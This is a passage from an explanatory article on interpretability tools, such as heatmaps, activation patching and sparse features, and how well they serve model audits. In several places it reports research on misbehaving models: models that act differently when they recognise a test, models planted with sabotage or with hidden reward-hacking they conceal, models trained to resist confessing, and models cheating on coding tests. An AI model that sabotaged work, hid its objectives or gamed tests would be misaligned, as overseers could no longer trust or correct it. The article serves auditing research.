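When a model refuses a request that insults a group, a heatmap could help show whether it reacted to the insult or to the group's name if these were separate words. If a single slur both names the group and makes the request toxic, the heatmap will highlight it in either case. A researcher who finds a candidate direction for toxicity inside the model can remove it and see whether the refusal disappears. If it does, the same direction may also offer a way to change the model's behaviour. This gives alignment researchers a good reason to prefer interventions, even to a heatmap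 that ranks every input correctly. But a patch that works on a hundred test prompts may still fail on an unusual one, and most patching experiments fall well short of showing that researchers can predict behaviour in new situations.

### Doubts about the practical gains

Saphra and Wiegreffe note that by 2023 some alignment researchers were questioning the value of mechanistic interpretability. One reason for doubt is that finding where a model handles something has often not helped researchers change it. The clearest case is Hase and colleagues' work on editing facts, in which the choice of layer mattered far more to an edit's success than the causal trace did.

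Features have had a similar record. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an outsider's guide to the field, concludes that using maps of features for practical work such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team at Google DeepMind had expected classifiers built on sparse features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. The features also worked poorly for removing knowledge from models, though they were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

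Localisation can still be useful. Researchers who claimed that a single direction controls a model's refusals could predict that removing it would make the model comply with harmful requests. Nanda, Engels and colleagues cite this as a good test of understanding. In a study of harmful multiple-choice questions, Anthropic traced most of the errors to one feature and largely fixed them by suppressing it. These successes are much narrower than the full account of a model that Elhage and colleagues had hoped for.

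### Priorities since 2025

Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. Several signatories had helped develop patching, including Nanda, Arthur Conmy (who led the work on automated circuit discovery) and János Kramár (who led the work on AtP\*). They were disappointed with progress toward that goal, including their own. They listed self-repair, the compensation that McGrath and colleagues had measured, as one obstacle because it prevents interventions from giving clean results.

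They now choose a concrete task related to safety and try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, training a probe or steering the model by adding a vector to its activations. In their main example, from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time on existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse features did not work better.

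That experiment required changing an activation and measuring the output, and it took very little understanding of how the model recognised a test. The team had stopped trying to find complete circuits but still used interventions.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey cites recent models as the reason for concern about unwritten reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, so developers need to investigate individual incidents.

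In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented a situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, so a fluent description can be plausible but wrong, as a heatmap can. The researchers checked their audit findings with independent methods.

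Some researchers still pursue full reverse-engineering. In an October 2026 essay that thezvi quotes at length, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Cammarata argues that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter for safety, because each explained neuron narrows down what its neighbours could be doing. A second post from Goodfire reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. But testingthewaters (2026) cautions in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether the techniques would work on models with unpublished designs.

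OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. In November 2026, it also signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, whose researchers will work inside the company. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, their main task is to use the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor and debug training runs.

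## What heatmaps can still do in a model audit

A model audit checks a model for a specific fault, such as rejecting job applicants because of where they live. This is narrower than working out the model's algorithm. If an auditor can show that an irrelevant input changes the decision, the developer can often act on that without knowing which attention heads carried the information.

Heatmaps are most useful early in an audit, because computing a rollout or relevance heatmap takes only one or two passes through the model, however long the document is.

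### Finding inputs worth testing

In a classic example from image recognition, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that a classifier recognised horses partly by a source tag in the corner of the photograph, because many of the horse pictures in its data had one. Heatmaps made with relevance propagation highlighted the tag, which gave the researchers a specific part of the image to test. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse, which was causal evidence that it used the tag. They also grouped thousands of heatmaps by similarity, so a person could look at a few typical ones from each group instead of all of them.

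Ali and colleagues did similar screening when they listed names that pushed a sentiment classifier towards a negative prediction. In both cases the cue was common enough to stand out, but a rare cue can disappear when an auditor averages scores over a large dataset.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in an audit that used conversations instead of heatmaps. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of them trained to sabotage work at Anthropic. The agent's average scores and summary report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A human auditor correctly identified all five models within two hours, mostly by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour. An auditor who screens with heatmaps should likewise look at the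 most extreme cases as well as the averages.

Heatmap methods can also help auditors choose what to patch. Relevance patching does this for hidden activations, and a plain input heatmap can be used to pick a few token positions to patch first. But the information may have moved to a position that looks unimportant on the heatmap, so auditors still need to check a sample of the unpatched positions.

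### Wafer maps and product photographs

Screening only works if the heatmaps track what the model uses. Rollout did this badly in the image-and-question models that Liu and colleagues tested, but much better in part of *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. The models in that study had to name the pattern of defects, such as a ring around the edge or a cluster in the centre, from maps showing which chips on a silicon wafer passed and which failed.

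The researchers tested heatmaps by setting pixels to zero, starting with the highest-scoring ones. Their deletion score is the area under the curve of the model's confidence in its original answer as pixels are removed, so lower is better. They compared rollout on a small vision transformer with several alternatives. Grad-CAM, designed for convolutional networks, weights a late layer's activations by the gradient of the chosen class. RISE needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It runs the model on 4,000 randomly masked copies of an image and gives high scores to pixels that tend to be visible when confidence is high.

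The researchers then repeated the procedure on MVTec, a dataset of photographs of manufactured objects and materials, where the models had to separate good items from defective ones. These are the deletion scores for the vision transformer on each dataset.

| Method | Wafer maps | MVTec photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.480 | not reported |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | not reported |
| Last layer's attention | 0.367 | 0.857 |
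| Rollout | 0.221 | 0.770 |
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.656 |

On the wafer maps, rollout was far better than chance and Grad-CAM was no better than chance, although both explained the same model. Rollout also beat the last layer's attention, so multiplying attention across layers helped. RISE beat rollout on both datasets, but it needed 4,000 forward passes per image instead of one.

On MVTec, Grad-CAM beat RISE in all three of the other models: two convolutional networks and a transformer that keeps a spatial map of the image. In one of the convolutional networks, Grad-CAM scored 0.413 and RISE scored 0.886, where lower is better. RISE's advantage over rollout in the vision transformer also depended on its settings. With a finer grid of masks, tested on 50 images instead of 200, RISE's score rose from 0.656 to 0.989, which was worse than rollout's.

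The wafer result depended just as much on how the researchers removed the pixels. When they blurred the highest-scoring pixels instead of setting them to zero, rollout's score went from 0.221 to 0.693, and the vision transformer dropped from first to third among the four models. Zero is a natural choice on a wafer map, where it means there is no chip at that point. Blurring mixes in neighbouring pixels and may leave enough of a small defect for the model to recognise. Photographs have no such value for absence, which is one reason a test result on wafers can't be assumed to hold for them.

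The convolutional networks show why an auditor can't skip this testing. They classified wafers more accurately than the vision transformer, and their Grad-CAM heatmaps were smooth and looked reasonable. Yet deleting pixels in the order the heatmaps ranked them had about the same effect as deleting them at random (0.486 against 0.498 in one network, 0.544 against 0.508 in the other). One network's heatmaps had nearly the same blob in the upper-left corner for every wafer.

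On MVTec, by contrast, rollout had the worst deletion score of the four models' standard heatmaps but overlapped most with the actual defects. It might help an inspector find scratches but mislead an auditor about what the model relied on.

Auditors need to test an explainer on the model and kind of data they are auditing. A reasonable minimum is to compare its ranking of inputs with a random one, remove inputs in at least two ways, and run a slower method such as RISE on a sample. RISE takes 800,000 forward passes for 200 images, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model.

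Checking that two heatmap methods agree is a poor substitute for a causal test. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They recommend publishing a heatmap with its assumptions, including what the method treats as a missing input.

### One head across many texts

Once patching has shown that a head matters, attention maps can also help describe what the head does. Wang and colleagues used them this way for the name task, but on a narrow set of sentences. Anthropic's HeadVis shows a head's behaviour across a broad sample of text.

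A user starts with a plot of all the model's heads, arranged by measures such as how often each one copies repeated text. Selecting a head brings up passages with each token coloured by the largest attention weight it gives to any other token. Hovering over a token shows where it attends. The tool also lists the tokens that give and receive the most attention, and it plots the head's queries, keys and outputs so that separate behaviours may appear as separate clusters. For a chosen pair of tokens, it can calculate which features produced the attention and what the head copied.

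The first of four case studies in Claude 3.5 Haiku examined a loose kind of induction head. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream". An ordinary induction head matches a repeated token, but the features showed that this one matched the vowel sound. It then copied the line break in the usual way.

The second head was already known to measure the width of a line of text. In ordinary text it also linked the parts of long words such as "interpretability" and the two tokens of a year such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776". These behaviours formed three separate clusters. An auditor who studied only line breaks would have labelled the head accurately but incompletely. Switching it off to fix a formatting fault might also have affected how the model reads dates.

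The researchers put different years into a fixed prompt and found that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the features had revealed this cutoff.

The third head had come up in Kamath and colleagues' work on multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It seems to find earlier content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, and choosing an answer is one case of this. The researchers' best guess is that this is a single general behaviour, but they can't describe it precisely enough to test the description on every example.

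The last head was the hardest to read from its attention map. It was tested on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one city was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. The pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently meaningless "a" with a weight of 0.87. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the weight to 0.08. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a", and the later head was responding to that information.

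Someone looking only at the coloured words would probably have dismissed the "a" as noise. The tests on narrow sentences had isolated a real mechanism, but they made the head look much more specialised than it was.

### Audits of models with planted faults

Deletion tests and case studies don't show whether a tool helps an auditor find a fault. Researchers have tested this by planting faults in models and asking auditors who don't know the answer to find them. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's 2025 exercise, in which four human teams investigated a model that had learned to exploit errors in the reward models used in its training and to conceal that it did so. Three of the teams found this hidden objective.

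With only four teams, it is hard to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that human auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer. Researchers have since turned to AI agents, which can investigate the same model many times with different tools.

In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. An agent that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised the success rate to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text.

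Tools that used the model's internals gave mixed results. They helped most on models that were trained on documents describing the behaviour and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing to it. On those models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger kind, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points.

Finding relevant evidence wasn't always enough to identify the fault. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. A sparse dictionary showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions and missed the cheating. A heatmap could fail in the same way if nobody turned its highlights into a specific test, though Sheshadri and colleagues did not test input heatmaps or circuits.

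Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, compared the two directly. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions from ten labelled fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. Each copy's hidden rule used one to four of the fields. Some copies learned to explain the true rule, others to give a false explanation that named other fields, and the rest had no training in explaining their decisions.

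An auditing model saw ten decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and had to work out the rule. The researchers then used that rule to predict the other decisions. Relevance patching served here as a heatmap method, giving each input field a score. The table shows the predictions' average accuracy in per cent.

| Evidence besides the ten decisions | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
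|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Input gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking a model to explain itself worked best when its explanations were truthful. Otherwise relevance patching worked best, and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Relevance patching's lead in accuracy was modest, partly because the auditor also had to guess numerical thresholds. It helped much more with naming the right fields, which was measured by a score that penalises both missed and wrongly named fields. In models with no explanation training, relevance patching raised that score from 61.6 to 78.4.

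Zhong and colleagues also examined why the tools differed. Relevance patching's scores varied mainly with whether a field was part of the hidden rule. Several other tools' scores depended more on which field it was than on whether the rule used it.

This is the best evidence here that input attribution can help an audit, but the task suited it. Every fault concerned which labelled field a model used, which is what an input heatmap is meant to show. A secret loyalty or a habit of cheating on tests doesn't correspond to a field like this. Circuit tracing may also have been at a disadvantage because it used existing transcoders for Gemma rather than ones trained on the altered copies.

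Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones, because fine-tuning can leave unusual traces in a model's activations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. A full investigation of this kind costs about one or two dollars, with an AI agent running 5 to 15 prompt edits.

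They then tested whether three tools that read activations helped an agent predict the effect of such edits. None did better than reading the conversation alone. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cue and the behaviour but rarely connected them. The researchers excluded patching because it would have been too close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict, and they did not test heatmaps. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists making internal tools clearly useful to automated auditors as an open problem.

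When an auditor can test for a fault by editing the input, doing so usually gives the strongest evidence for the effort involved. Karvonen and colleagues point out that internal tools matter most where no clean edit exists, such as when an auditor wants to know whether a model behaved well because it recognised the test but didn't say so.

### A hypothetical hiring audit

Suppose a company uses a transformer to decide which job applicants to interview, and an auditor has to check whether the model treats people differently because of where they live. In this invented example, the auditor has 10,000 applications of about 400 tokens each, and the model has 24 layers.

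The auditor first makes a relevance heatmap for every application. This takes the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes, counting a backward pass as two, whereas removing each token in turn would take four million. The postcode is among the five highest-scoring items in 600 applications, so it is a good candidate for testing, but this doesn't show that it affects anyone's chances.

The auditor then replaces the postcode in those 600 applications with one from a poorer area, changing the town to match. The average probability of an interview falls from 62% to 48%. Replacing it with a postcode from a similar area gives 61%, so merely changing the text does not explain the drop. These two sets of replacements take 1,200 runs and show that the model's decisions depend on the address in these applications, which may be all the audit needs.

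An auditor who suspected the postcode from the start could have skipped the heatmaps. Replacing the address in all 10,000 applications takes 10,000 runs on top of the original scoring. That is a third of the compute needed for the heatmaps, and it gives better evidence. The heatmaps were worth making only if the auditor didn't know which of the 400 tokens to suspect.

The company might reply that the model is estimating how far each applicant would have to travel. The auditor can test this, again without looking inside the model, by making more replacements with areas that are the same distance from the office but differ in average income.

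Activation patching is useful if the developer wants to know where to intervene. The developer would copy activations between the original and altered applications, one layer at a time, at the three postcode tokens and the final token. This takes 96 runs per pair, or 9,600 for 100 pairs. A successful patch identifies a place where the information can change the decision, subject to the usual limits of patching. Finding and testing a full circuit would take many more runs and probably weeks of a researcher's time, so it would be worth doing only if the company needed to know how the model combines the address with other evidence.

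| Evidence | Claim it permits | Claim it does not permit | Cost in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap alone | The postcode scores highly under this method and is worth testing. | The postcode changes decisions, or inputs with low scores don't. | About 3 runs per application |
| Heatmap and input replacement | Changing the address in this way changes the interview probability by this much in these applications. | The model uses the address for a particular reason, or other changes would have the same effect. | 1 further run per replacement |
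| Activation patch | Replacing the information at this site changes the decision in these pairs. | This is the only site that matters, or the place where the model worked the information out. | 1 run per site and pair |
| Tested circuit | These components account for most of the behaviour and correctly predict the tested interventions. | No other circuit would do as well, or the account holds for unfamiliar applications. | Thousands of runs or more, and weeks of work |

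A clean heatmap may be the most dangerous result for an auditor. Even if the postcode had received a low score in every application, the model might still have used it. The town and the postcode might each be enough to identify the area, so removing only one would change nothing. The postcode might matter only by changing where the model attends, an effect that some relevance rules leave out. If the heatmap shows attention weights, a vendor could have trained the model to put little attention on the address while still relying on it, as Pruthi and colleagues did with gender. Or the method might not work on this model, as with the heatmaps that showed the same blob for every wafer.

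For this reason, an auditor should replace sensitive inputs even when the heatmap doesn't highlight them, and should change related clues together. It also helps to plant the fault in a copy of the model and check that the heatmap reveals it. The planted fault has to match the one the auditor is looking for. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested auditing tools on models with planted clinical biases. All three tools that used the models' internals helped the auditor find racial bias, but one of them, steering, made age bias harder to find.

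Removing the postcode from future applications might not solve the company's problem. After retraining, the model could infer the area from an applicant's school or previous employer, and the auditor might not think to test either. A second round of heatmaps could then be worth the 30,000 runs it takes, because it may point to the new cue.
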